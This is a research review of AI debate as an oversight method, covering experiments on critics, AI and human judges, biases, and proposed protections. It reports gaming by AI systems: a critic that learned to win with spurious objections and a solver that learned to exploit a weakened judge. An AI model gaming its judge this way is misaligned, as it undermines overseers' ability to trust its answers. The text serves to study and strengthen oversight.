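Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the task may explain the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they limited how long it could reason, perhaps to leave it something to learn. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it.

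### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested untrained critics. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The table compares debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer spoke. The gain is in a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

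| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

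The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but it was still significant.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat its objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic, instead treating the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarising it. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

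When debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The rate at which they did so fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. A proposer's explanation can help a judge see why a right answer is right, but it also makes a wrong answer look convincing. A critic can give the judge a reason to disagree, such as an input on which the program fails. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not have the same effect, because it only gave the judge more advocacy.

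Many AI judges seem to lean towards accepting answers. For the three best judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, 60–65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers. But Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers before debate, and the largest change after debate was that it accepted more of them.

There is some evidence of the same benefit in people. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

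### Protections that researchers have tested

Extra turns of debate help some judges. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. But when the solver could also reply to the critique, it was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critique alone. The extra turn didn't help the normal judge, just as rebuttals hadn't helped Elasky and colleagues' judges.

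Limiting the length of speeches also helped. In early tests without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. A limit would probably help human judges too, because Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders relied heavily on saying more.

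In Liu and colleagues' experiment, knowing about a bias did not protect judges. Those who said they were familiar with the style in their debate followed it as often as everyone else. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an untouched one.

The 88 people who correctly named the rewritten side had chosen it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%). But they named it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were also no better than the others at identifying the culprit.

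Paying attention to inconsistencies looks promising, but there is very little evidence for it. Nine people explained their verdict by pointing to a contradiction in a story or in someone's testimony, and all nine were right. But they had all read the easiest story, which had a 72% success rate, so nine people chosen at random would all be right about 5% of the time. Eight of the nine had read a rewritten debate, and two of those eight (25%) chose the rewritten side, compared with 63% of the others who gave explanations. If three more of the eight had chosen that side, the rates would have been about the same.

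Physical evidence was a good guide only in some stories. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on it were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. Many of the others suspected a colonel because his large pockets could have hidden the necklace, and overlooked a clue in the heel marks. In the easiest story, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the rewritten debates, 69% of the people who relied on physical evidence still chose the rewritten side.

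Abstaining when unsure works only if judges are more often right when they are more confident, and experiments have produced mixed results on that. Carro and colleagues' most confident judges were right about three quarters of the time, while Liu and colleagues' were right less than half the time. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' debates set the culprit against an innocent suspect who looked especially guilty. If so, a judge's confidence may be least useful when somebody has designed the debate to mislead her.

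### Protections that are still only proposals

Liu and colleagues suggest asking debate judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the answers to objections before choosing a side. They draw on research about courtroom judges, who also make intuitive errors, and report that checklists have made decisions more consistent from one judge to another. But more consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and a shared checklist could lead jurors to make the same mistakes, which would weaken a varied jury.

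Another proposal is to train judges. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment received feedback after every session, which may have helped them, but there was no comparison group without feedback.

The case for varied human juries also lacks a direct test. Voting helped the people who read Carro and colleagues' debates, but those debaters argued for fixed statements and could not steer towards a mistake the jurors shared. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a way to strengthen the debate protocol itself, but its summary presents this as only a partial remedy.

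### From AI judges to people

All the results about training come from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed during training, whereas a person might learn to recognise a trick, or might get tired and stop reading carefully. Their judge and debaters were also similar models, and a person may make different kinds of mistakes. Kenton and colleagues add that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from plausible argument when there is no definite answer to check, as there is in mathematics.

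People and AI judges seem to share some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose debates that had swayed AI judges, and these swayed people too. But they did not show people the debates they had rejected, so their results don't show how well an AI judge predicts what will mislead a person.

The size of a bias also varies between AI judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of one small model's verdicts, but only 12–15% of the stronger models' verdicts. The bias measured in one AI judge is therefore a poor estimate of the bias in another, and an even worse estimate of the bias in a person.

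Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are a better guide for the patient than their percentages. The first is easy to meet, because a capable critic would know more than she does about heart tracings. The second is harder, because she often cannot check the critic's claims and has to take its word for them, much like the two judges that gained nothing from a critic. A critic should therefore, where possible, raise objections that a layperson can check.
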